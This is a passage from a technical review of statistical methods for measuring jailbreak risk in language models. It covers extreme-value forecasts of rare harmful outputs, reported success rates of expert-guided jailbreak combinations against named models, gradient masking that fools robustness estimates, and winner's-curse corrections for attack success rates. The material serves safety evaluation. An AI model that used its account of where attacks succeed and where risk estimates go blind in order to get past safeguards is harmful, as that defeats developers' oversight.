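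*STADS* tested its forecasts on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to find faults. Across ten runs on each of six programs, forecasts up to four hours ahead ranged from 20% too low to 50% too high during the first twelve hours. From the eighteenth hour onwards, they were within 2% of the true number of execution paths. The early errors are more relevant to jailbreak portfolios, which often contain a few dozen strategies, whereas one fuzzing run had tried about 64 million inputs after twelve hours.

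The fuzzer also adapts, keeping inputs that reached new parts of the program and altering them further. In one run it had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. An attacker who builds on partial successes could cause a similar jump. *STADS* limits its estimates to what the same tool could find, and compares this limit to that of a fishing net, which misses any species smaller than its mesh.

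Timm and colleagues provide direct evidence of how much the choice of strategies matters. They assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or hacking.

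| Target model | Universal among random combinations | Universal among expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The random results are a sound basis for predicting the next thousand random combinations, but they would have underestimated the experts' success rate by a factor of 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini. The experts used the same building blocks and did not tailor their choices to any one model. Their combinations mostly worked well in the same fields as the random ones, but succeeded more often.

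The zeros for Claude and GPT-5.6 don't rule out a large number of universal jailbreaks in the pool. If the 1,000 random combinations were drawn uniformly from the pool, finding no successes is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, so even a complete search of the pool would not have covered those.

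## What extreme value theory can forecast

The forecasts so far concern how many behaviours an attacker will break. An evaluator may also want to know how effective the best single prompt will be. For example, if the best of 1,000 attack prompts succeeds once in a thousand tries, how often will the best of 100,000 succeed? Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such questions. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels.

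### The theorem on maxima

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent draws from one distribution, and let $F(x)$ be the chance that a single draw is at most $x$. The largest draw is at most $x$ only if all of them are, so

$$P\left(\max_i X_i \le x\right)=F(x)^n.$$

The formula is exact, but using it requires knowing $F$ at the very top of its range, where a sample has few or no values and small errors have large effects. For example, the largest of 100,000 draws has a 0.005% chance of staying below $x$ if $F(x)$ is 0.9999, and a 37% chance if $F(x)$ is 0.99999.

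A theorem by Ronald Fisher, Leonard Tippett and Boris Gnedenko narrows the possibilities. Suppose that, after suitable shifting and rescaling, the distribution of the maximum approaches a fixed shape $G$ as $n$ grows. Then, apart from its location and scale,

$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-(1+\xi z)^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

which becomes $\exp(-e^{-z})$ when $\xi=0$. The number $\xi$ depends only on how quickly the upper tail of the original distribution thins out.

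| Type | $\xi$ | Upper tail | Example | The maximum as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0 | Thins out roughly exponentially | Exponential, normal | Usually rises slowly, often like $\log n$ |
| Fréchet | Above 0 | Follows a power law | Pareto | Rises like a power of $n$ |
| Reverse Weibull | Below 0 | Stops at a finite ceiling | Uniform | Approaches the ceiling |

The theorem doesn't tell an evaluator which type applies or how large $n$ must be, and for some distributions no limiting shape exists.

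A sample has only one maximum, which is too little to fit a curve to. One remedy is to split the sample into blocks and use the maximum of each. Another is to use every value above a high threshold $u$. James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved that whenever maxima follow one of the three types, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold follow a matching law:

$$P(X-u>y \mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

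or $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when $\xi=0$. Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ is the same as before. In the Gumbel case, the logarithm of this probability falls along a straight line as $y$ increases.

The threshold must be high enough to exclude ordinary values, which the theorem doesn't cover, but low enough to leave enough points to fit. *Surprise* (Bahri, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), a method for shortening lists of search results, drops the lowest scores one by one until the fit stops improving. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) also prefer a threshold to block maxima, because fits to the maxima are sensitive to the number and size of the blocks.

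### From the ten highest scores to one prompt in 100,000

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme value theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They consider many prompts meant to elicit the same behaviour, each with its own elicitation probability $p$. They call the highest $p$ among $n$ prompts the worst-query risk, and they want to forecast it from a much smaller number of tested prompts, $m$.

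Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, a straight line drawn through its highest values would soon reach impossible numbers. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each $p$ to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit. A $p$ of 0.001 gives a score of −1.93, a $p$ of 0.5 gives 0.37, and the score grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1.

They then assume that the scores have a tail of the Gumbel type. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. In the tail,

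$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

with $a$ negative. To find $a$ and $b$, they fit a line by least squares to the ten highest scores. The fit needs an estimate of how rare each of these scores is. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out from the published graph that the method gives the $i$-th highest score a share of $i/(m+1)$. Extending the line to a share of $1/n$ and converting back gives the forecast:

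$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=\exp\left(-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}\right).$$

(The original paper prints $b$ with the opposite sign in the first formula, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of prompts reach $p=0.0001$ and the top 0.1% reach $p=0.001$. Then $-\log p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies that factor again for each further tenfold increase in $n$.

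| Rarity of the prompt | $-\log p$ | $\psi$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 0.05 |

The best of 100,000 prompts should therefore succeed about 2% of the time. If $p$ instead kept rising tenfold at each step, the forecast would be 10% for the best of 100,000 and an impossible 1,000% for the best of ten million.

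Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten points is uncertain by about 30%. An error of that size in either direction would change the forecast from 2% to about 1% or 4%.

The theorem allows three types of tail, and Jones and colleagues justify choosing Gumbel by analogy with language model training. The logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. They suggest that drawing more prompts and keeping the best resembles further training, so $\psi$ should rise linearly with $\log n$. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from tests.

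### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, all from the same instruction. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. For $p$, Jones and colleagues used the probability that the target would answer with one particular sentence containing the information, computed directly from the target's token probabilities. They then measured $p$ for up to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

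They compared the method with a simpler baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They call this baseline log-normal because it makes $-\log p$ log-normal, whereas in Biroli's model $p$ itself is log-normal. The table gives the mean error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Prompts scored | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
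|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| All sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. With larger evaluation sets, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The mean error at 1,000 prompts was still 1.3, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 100 on average. The paper's introduction reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten, but the detailed results don't include an evaluation size of 900.

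The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest $p$ in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%.

In this test $p$ was the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. These probabilities were so small that the mean absolute errors were all below 0.02. In a smaller test that came closer to the real risk, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a keyword for the information. Forecasts of the highest $p$ among 1,000 to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, whereas reusing the highest value from the evaluation set was off by a factor of about 3. When no prompt in the evaluation set had reached $p=0.5$ but a later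 one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. However, an answer can contain a keyword without being useful, and these forecasts covered at most a hundredfold increase in the number of prompts.

The same fitted line also gives the share of prompts whose $p$ exceeds some level, such as 0.5. The mean error for these forecasts was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. The baseline's error is so large because slightly underestimating the highest scores leads to greatly underestimating how many prompts exceed a given score.

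A third quantity, the aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one success when an attacker draws one answer to each of $n$ prompts. For prompts from one source, it depends on the average $p$ rather than the highest, so it can be close to 100% even when the worst-query risk is tiny. Forecasts of aggregate risk made from 1,000 prompts had a mean error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, versus 2.5 for the baseline.

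The method was not always more accurate than the baseline. Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. When they combined the results of ten questions at a time, the two methods had similar errors.

They then used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts, one better at it and the other cheaper. The forecasts picked the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The method can therefore detect large differences between sources of prompts but is not much help with small ones.

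### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method independently and got a less favourable result. They used real user prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and defined $p$ as the probability that the model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest $p$ was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest $p$ among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

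They trace such errors to noise, to a curved tail and to kinds of prompt that the evaluation set missed. Noise affects every model in the same way. The method treats the best of 1,000 prompts as roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt, but on a logarithmic scale the best prompt is rarer than that on average, so the fitted line tends to rise too fast. When the line is fitted to ten points, forecasts are too high on average, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Other rules for assigning shares can remove the average error, but not the scatter.

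Even when the Gumbel type is correct, the tail can be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The normal distribution, for example, belongs to the Gumbel type, but its tail becomes steadily steeper. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the top 1% would lie above 2.33 and the top 0.1% above 3.09. A straight line through these points puts the one-in-100,000 score at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. Only about one score in 500,000 would exceed 4.62. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the forecast is too low.

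Missing an entire kind of prompt in evaluation is more dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that works far better than anything else. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt, while 100,000 prompts in deployment are almost certain to contain one. The ten highest scores then come only from ordinary prompts and give no sign that another kind exists. Schwarzer and Niekum built a test like this, in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts contained specially optimised text. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually included none of these, but a deployment set of 891 usually included at least one.

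Missed kinds of prompts are probably more of a problem for WildChat than for the main test by Jones and colleagues, because WildChat's prompts come from many people. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts cause a model to use excessive computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions as well as between models.

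Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that comparing ordinary prompts cannot rule out a problem in the tail. Two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures of difference and still have very different one-in-$n$ scores, because changing two prompts in every $n$ is enough to produce the gap. But an evaluator who can justify a limit on the difference can allow for it. If high scores are at most ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the evaluator can forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 2% to 5%.

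A ceiling on $p$ has the opposite effect. The score $\psi$ can grow without limit only if $p$ can approach 1. Suppose a separate filter catches 99% of harmful answers whatever the prompt, so that $p$ cannot exceed 0.01. This ceiling can't be detected from the measured values of 0.0001 and 0.001, but it makes the forecast of 0.02 impossible. Schwarzer and Niekum found a similar error when they scored about 600,000 real conversations for toxicity. Forecasts for 50,000 conversations based on 5,000 were too high on average. They attribute this to a ceiling on the scores, which the highest scores in the larger set approached.

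### Forecasts for unseen prompts without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues made forecasts for new prompts without assuming any shape for the tail. They took their estimates of $p$ for the paraphrased requests described earlier, 7,725 in all, and split them at random into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). If $\hat F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation prompts with $p$ at or below some level $\tau$, the forecast chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds that level is

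$$1-\hat F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1% of the evaluation prompts exceed $\tau$, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too. Angell and colleagues report that the forecasts closely matched the deployment set at several levels of $\tau$. Their importance sampling improves on the main test by Jones and colleagues in one respect, because it estimates the chance of any harmful answer, not just of one fixed sentence.

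The forecast cannot go beyond the highest $p$ in the evaluation set, though. For any higher $\tau$, $\hat F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast is zero for every $n$. The plug-in estimate of ASR@N has the same fault. If none of about 2,300 evaluation prompts is above $\tau$, the true share above it could still be about 0.13%, even if the prompts were independent. At that rate, 5,000 new prompts would almost certainly include a prompt above $\tau$. The Gumbel-tail method does give a forecast here, but it depends on the assumed tail.

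The random split also made the test easier. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request had some in both sets. The result therefore shows that the method can forecast the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. To test it on new requests, an evaluator would have to keep all the paraphrases of a request in the same set.

### A dozen strategies or 100,000 generated prompts

The theorem requires independent draws from one unchanging source. Jones and colleagues met this requirement by having one model write every prompt from the same instruction, with no feedback on which earlier prompts had worked. Anyone with that model and instruction can draw another 100,000 prompts, so a forecast for the best of them is well defined.

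A portfolio of a dozen published attacks has no such source. People invented the attacks at different times, often after seeing why earlier ones failed, and the evaluator picked them for their reputation or variety. The thirteenth attack won't be drawn from any distribution $F$, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The portfolio is also too small to show the tail of the score distribution. The ten highest of twelve scores are nearly the whole sample, so a line fitted to them mostly describes ordinary strategies. The method would treat the best strategy as a one-in-13 draw, and a forecast for the best of 100 would extend the line to strategies almost eight times rarer. Adding near-copies of the same attacks would give the fit more points but no more independent draws.

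Strategies can be suitable data for extreme value theory if they are sampled at random. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of building blocks. These all came from one source, so the theory could in principle forecast the best of the next 100,000 random combinations, but not the best of the combinations that experts helped to choose.

Generated prompts meet the independence requirement, but their scores can still have a curved tail or a low ceiling. An evaluator can check for this over a limited range by using a small random sample of a large set to forecast the set's highest score, as Jones and colleagues did. They did not test attackers who adjust their prompts in response to the model, so a forecast from 100,000 generated prompts is not an upper bound on what a search that rewrites prompts could find.

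### CLEVER and the problem of hidden gradients

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used the same theory to measure the robustness of image classifiers, seven years before the work of Jones and colleagues. It introduced CLEVER, a measure intended not to depend on any particular attack. A successful attack shows that some alteration of a picture is large enough to fool the classifier, while CLEVER estimates the size below which no alteration could.

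Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class. The rival wins once $g$ falls to zero. If $g$ never changes faster than a rate $L$ near the original picture $x_0$, an alteration must have a size of at least

$$\frac{g(x_0)}{L}$$

to make the rival win. With a lead of 2 and a maximum rate of 4, for example, no alteration smaller than 0.5 can do it.

This is a guarantee if $L$ is known, but for a large network nobody can search every nearby picture for the steepest gradient, or rate of change. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random nearby pictures and recorded the steepest gradient in each batch. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and used its ceiling as the estimate of $L$. In the Gumbel-tail method, a ceiling is instead a source of error.

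The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all pictures, and the scores were usually smaller than the alterations that attacks needed, as a lower bound should be. But a good fit did not guarantee a correct ceiling. On Inception-v3, a large classifier, one attack succeeded with an alteration smaller than the CLEVER score on 15% to 25% of pictures, depending on the rival class. On one small network, with the runner-up class as the rival, the average score was 0.599, but the same attack needed an average alteration of only 0.262.

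*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that CLEVER's error could be unlimited. Its example is an easily fooled classifier with an added first step that rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels. The classifier works almost as before and is just as easy to fool, but its output now changes only in sudden jumps. Random samples almost never land on a jump, so every measured gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust.

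The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep but continuous ramp. The theory then applies, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as one likes. The same thing can happen by accident when a computer rounds a tiny gradient to zero. Researchers call such effects gradient masking, and they already knew that it defeated many attacks. CLEVER was supposed to avoid the weaknesses of attacks by giving a lower bound, but Goodfellow pointed out that it only estimates that bound, and the estimate is not itself a bound.

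The narrow ramps cause the same kind of error as a rare kind of prompt missing from an evaluation set. In both cases, the sample represents the common region accurately but contains no information about the small region that matters. An attacker can search for that region even if random sampling never reaches it.

Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) offered a partial remedy in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They replace a step such as rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, so that the gradients again reflect the classifier's underlying sensitivity. This works if the evaluator knows which step is masking the gradients. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case, but he was still concerned that an evaluator who doesn't know about the masking would get a high score and no warning that it is wrong.

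## How choosing the best result biases the number

When an evaluator tests several attacks and reports the highest success rate, a second test of the winning attack will usually give a lower rate. Each measured rate is the attack's true rate plus chance error, and an attack is more likely to come first when its error is positive. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, and it appears even if each measurement is unbiased.

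### Twenty equal attacks

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 attacks, each of which truly breaks 20% of behaviours. The true rate here is the share that the attack would break across the whole population from which the evaluator draws behaviours. With 100 behaviours per test, the standard error of each measured rate is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the top score averages $20+1.87\times 4$, about 27.5%. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of behaviours gives 27.7%.) A second test of the winner would average 20%.

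The bias grows with the number of candidates, and the usual 95% confidence interval becomes unreliable.

| Equal attacks tested | Average top score | How often the usual 95% interval contains the winner's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 88% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 8% |

If one attack is far better than the rest, it wins whatever the sampling errors are, and its score is almost unbiased. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) points out that the bias depends on the gap between the leading candidates relative to the sampling error. A large test set reduces that error but doesn't remove the bias if the gap between the leading attacks is even smaller.

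The main example is a trial of a US job-training programme at 13 sites. Only the San Jose site showed a large gain, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried to reproduce San Jose's programme at 12 other sites, earnings fell by an estimated $1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the top site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. But in the actual data, San Jose was so far ahead that correcting for selection changed its estimate by at most $3, so selection could not explain the failed replication. Similarly, if an attack does worse in a later test, selection is a plausible reason only if other attacks had scored close to it in the first test.

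### Attacks tested on the same behaviours

The calculation assumed independent errors, as if each attack had its own 100 behaviours. Evaluators normally run every attack on the same list. If the list happens to be easy, all the measured rates are too high together, which doesn't help any one attack to win. When every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average top score is

$$20\%+1.87\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

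With $\rho=0.5$ it is 25.3%, and with $\rho=0.9$ it is 22.4%. At a correlation of 0.5, any two of the attacks succeed together on 12% of behaviours, compared with 4% if they were independent.

The shared part of the error remains, however. At $\rho=0.5$, its standard deviation is 2.8 points, and it affects all the attacks equally. An evaluator who makes claims only about the 100 listed behaviours can ignore it. Luck in individual attempts is then the only source of error, and it still inflates the winner's score unless every behaviour either always breaks or never does.

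### Settings, defences and the moment of stopping

Attacks also have settings, such as a temperature or a template, and researchers often report only the result from the best setting. If each of the 20 attacks in the example is the best of five equally good versions, the evaluator has chosen among 100 candidates, and the average top score is 30%. Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons. If the errors are independent, a new method tried with five settings scores 4.7 points higher on average than an equally good method tried with one.

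Developers make the opposite choice when they pick the defence or checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) with the lowest measured risk. That measurement tends to understate the true risk, because the candidate with the lowest result is likely to be one whose result was lowered by chance. If 20 defences each truly fail on 20% of behaviours, the lowest measured failure rate among them averages about 13%.

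*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the earlier analysis to every position in a ranking. In simulations based on estimates of how US areas affect children's later income, estimates were too high at the top of the ranking and too low at the bottom. The usual confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely at both ends and more often than necessary in the middle. With a much more precise set of estimates, the typical error was close to zero at every rank. A table of models ranked by attack success rate should show the same pattern, with the safest-looking models the most likely to have measured rates below their true rates.

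One evaluation can select both the strongest attack and the best defence. Suppose a developer runs 20 attacks on each of 20 defences and keeps the defence whose highest measured attack success rate is lowest. If every true success rate is 20% and all errors are independent, the highest measured rate for that defence averages about 24%. The upward bias from picking attacks is larger here than the downward bias from picking defences, but it could be smaller with fewer attacks or more defences.

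Stopping a test based on its results is also a form of selection. Suppose a team tests a defence on 50 behaviours and stops if the attack success rate is below 20%, but otherwise tests 50 more and reports the combined rate. If the true rate is 20%, the reported rate averages 15.0% when the team stops early and 22.0% when it continues, or 18.9% overall. A team that stopped when an attack looked strong would instead overestimate the rate on average.

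García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, describe a related case, in which researchers collect more data only after a promising first result and drop the question otherwise. If several teams do this and publish only the studies they continued, the literature overstates the effect. The general correction replaces the ordinary probability of the data, $f(y;\theta)$, with

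$$f_S(y;\theta)=\frac{f(y;\theta)\,p(y)}{\varphi(\theta)}.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the chance that data $y$ lead to a reported result, and $\varphi(\theta)$ is the overall chance of a report when the true value is $\theta$. The formula requires a known selection rule, so if nobody recorded how many attacks or settings a team tried and abandoned, the published results are not enough to compute the correction.

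| What the evaluator chooses | Effect on the reported attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The strongest attack | Too high |
| An attack's best settings | Too high, most of all for the most heavily tuned attack |
| The defence or checkpoint with the lowest measured risk | Too low |
| When to stop | Biased towards the kind of result that ends the test |

### When union coverage needs no correction

Union coverage also takes a maximum, but separately for each behaviour, and the true quantity it estimates includes the same maximum. If the evaluator fixes the portfolio in advance, each behaviour counts once, as broken or unbroken, and union coverage is an ordinary proportion. Apart from judging errors, it is an unbiased estimate of the share of behaviours that the portfolio would break with the same number of attempts. In the example, if the 20 attacks succeed independently, their true union coverage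 is $1-0.8^{20}$, or 98.8%, and the measured value averages the same.

The reported number needs correcting if the evaluator tunes the portfolio on the same behaviours used to score it. Three independent attacks that each succeed on 20% of behaviours have a true combined success rate (their union) of 48.8%. If an evaluator tests 20 separate portfolios of three such attacks and reports the highest measured union, that figure averages about 58%. Building a portfolio greedily from a single pool of 20 attacks has a similar effect, because there are 1,140 ways to choose three of them and the evaluator keeps a combination that happened to suit these particular behaviours.

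The same applies when red-teamers study the behaviours that are still unbroken and write new strategies for them. Any successes count as real breaks, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the share of the listed behaviours that can be broken. It doesn't show that the finished portfolio would break as large a share of other behaviours. To estimate how well an attacker would do by tuning on every new target, the evaluator must repeat the whole tuning process on new behaviours with the same budget.

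### Which true value to estimate

Before correcting a top score, an evaluator has to decide what it should estimate. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the true value of the selected candidate from the true value of the best candidate. Suppose attack A comes first with 28% but truly succeeds 20% of the time, while attack B truly succeeds 24% of the time. The top score is 8 points above A's true rate and 4 points above the best true rate. The difference of 4 points is the *regret*, the loss from picking A instead of B. In general,

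$$\text{error for the selected candidate}-\text{error for the best candidate}=\text{regret}.$$

A developer about to deploy a chosen defence needs to know the selected candidate's true value, while a claim about the strongest attack in a portfolio depends on the best candidate's true value. The top score overestimates both on average, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

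In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no single method was best for every purpose. The uncorrected score did best when the candidates differed greatly. When they were nearly equal, the least biased method was cross-fitting, in which the analyst picks a winner on each half of the data, measures it on the other half, and averages the two results. Corrections also tend to make estimates noisier. But using all the data without correction is best for choosing a candidate, because regret depends only on which one is chosen.

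### Retesting on fresh behaviours

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of behaviours and measure it with another. If the winner breaks a share $\hat A$ of $n'$ fresh behaviours, the ordinary interval is valid:

$$\hat A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat A(1-\hat A)}{n'}}.$$

In the example, the original comparison took 2,000 runs. Retesting only the winner on 100 fresh behaviours adds 100 runs, or 5%. The new estimate averages 20%, with a margin of error of about 7.8 points either way.

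The fresh behaviours must be independent of the old ones, so paraphrases of requests used for selection don't count. A fresh set can also test only one choice, because if the evaluator dislikes the result and switches to another attack, the set has become part of the selection.

An evaluator who has no new behaviours can split the existing 100, using 50 to choose the attack or defence and the other 50 to measure it. This widens the margin of error to about 11 points and makes the choice worse. In the job-training simulations, Andrews and colleagues found that selecting a site with half the data lowered the chosen site's true benefit by over 25%. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator is more likely to miss the strongest attack or deploy an inferior defence.

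### Simultaneous intervals and the zoom correction

An evaluator can also keep all the data and widen the interval. A simultaneous method makes intervals for all $m$ candidates that are jointly correct 95% of the time, so the winner's interval is correct at least that often. The Bonferroni version divides the permitted error rate $\alpha$ equally among the candidates:

$$x_{\max}\pm z_{1-\alpha/(2m)}\,\sigma.$$

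With 20 candidates and $\alpha=0.05$, the multiplier $z$ is 3.02 instead of 1.96. A typical top score of 27.5% has an interval of 15.4% to 39.6%. The method also works for the lowest score. If the safest-looking of 20 defences scores 12.5%, its interval extends to 24.6%, so the test cannot rule out a true failure rate of 20%.

Here $m$ must count every candidate that could have been selected as the best, including any abandoned settings. The multiplier grows fairly slowly as candidates are added, reaching only 3.48 with 100 of them.

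Bonferroni charges as much for a hopeless candidate as for a close rival. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, avoid most of this waste with their *zoom correction*. Let $S(r)$ be a limit on the chance that one measurement is wrong by more than $r$, and let $\hat\Delta_j$ be candidate $j$'s measured distance behind the winner. The lower end of the interval lies a distance $r$ below the top score, where $r$ solves

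$$\alpha=\sum_{j=1}^{m}S\left(\max\left\{r,\frac{\hat\Delta_j-r}{3}\right\}\right).$$

For the upper end, the minus sign becomes a plus. If every candidate is close to the winner, each term is $S(r)$ and the result is the same as Bonferroni's. A candidate far behind adds almost nothing to the sum, because it could have won only through a very large error. This leaves the rest of the permitted error for the candidates close to the winner.

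In the example of equal attacks, the lowest score is typically 12.5%, which is 15 points below the highest. The zoom correction improves the lower end of Bonferroni's interval only if some score is more than four times Bonferroni's margin below the highest, or 48 points here. It improves the upper end only if some score is more than twice that margin below the highest, or 24 points. The zoom correction therefore gives the same interval as Bonferroni, 15.4% to 39.6%.

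The zoom correction does better when the portfolio contains many useless attacks. Suppose 15 of the 20 attacks are fixed disguises that scored 0%, and the other five are searches that scored between 60% and 70%. The standard error of a rate measured on 100 behaviours is at most 5 points. If we use 5 points for every attack, Bonferroni gives an interval of 55% to 85% for the highest-scoring attack. The zoom correction gives 57% to 83%, which is almost as narrow as if the evaluator had tested only the five searches.

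The zoom correction also allows any dependence between the errors, so the attacks can share behaviours. The same interval covers the true rate of the strongest attack in the portfolio, even if a different attack happened to score highest. The method can also list the attacks that might truly be the strongest, by including every attack within twice the lower margin of the top score. In the example of equal attacks, the list includes all 20.

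Zrnic and Fithian applied the zoom correction to a 2024 leaderboard of language models based on users' preferences. The ordinary simultaneous method left nine models that could have had the highest true win rate, and the zoom correction reduced these to six.

### Intervals conditional on having won

A simultaneous method gives a correct interval in 95% of all evaluations, whichever candidate wins. A developer may want a stronger guarantee, called conditional coverage, for the defence that won. It means that the interval is correct in at least 95% of the evaluations in which that particular defence comes first.

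Andrews and colleagues obtain this from the fact that a winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. If the errors are independent and normal, the winner's score $x$ follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score $x_2$ cut off:

$$F(x;\mu)=\frac{\Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{x_2-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi\left(\frac{x_2-\mu}{\sigma}\right)},$$

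where $\mu$ is the winner's true rate and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Solving $F=0.5$ for $\mu$ gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Solving $F=0.975$ and $F=0.025$ gives the lower and upper ends of a 95% interval.

In the example, the runner-up typically scores 25.6%. The corrected estimate for the winner is 22.6%, much closer to the true 20% than the measured 27.5%. But the interval runs from below zero to 34.6%, because a winner that barely beat the runner-up may have done so only through a very large error, and the data cannot rule this out. If the runner-up had scored only 15%, the interval would be about 19% to 35%, almost the same as without the correction.

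The average length of these intervals can be infinite. In *Inference for Losers*, New Orleans ranked last of 50 areas with an estimated effect of −0.391 on adult income rank per year of childhood, just behind Fresno at −0.377. The conditional correction changed the estimate to +0.206, with an interval from −0.52 to 2.86.

Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method unless someone needs the conditional guarantee. It starts with a simultaneous interval at a stricter level, such as 99.5%, then applies the conditional correction on the assumption that this interval contains the true value. The resulting interval is never longer than the first. As *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes, the hybrid interval contains the true value 95% of the time overall, but this rate is no longer guaranteed for each particular winner.

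| Method, for a top score of 27.5% | 95% interval | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.7% to 35.3% | Contains the true rate only 60% of the time |
| Winner retested on 100 fresh behaviours | About 12% to 28% on average | Needs 100 more behaviours |
| Bonferroni | 15.4% to 39.6% | No guarantee for a particular winner |
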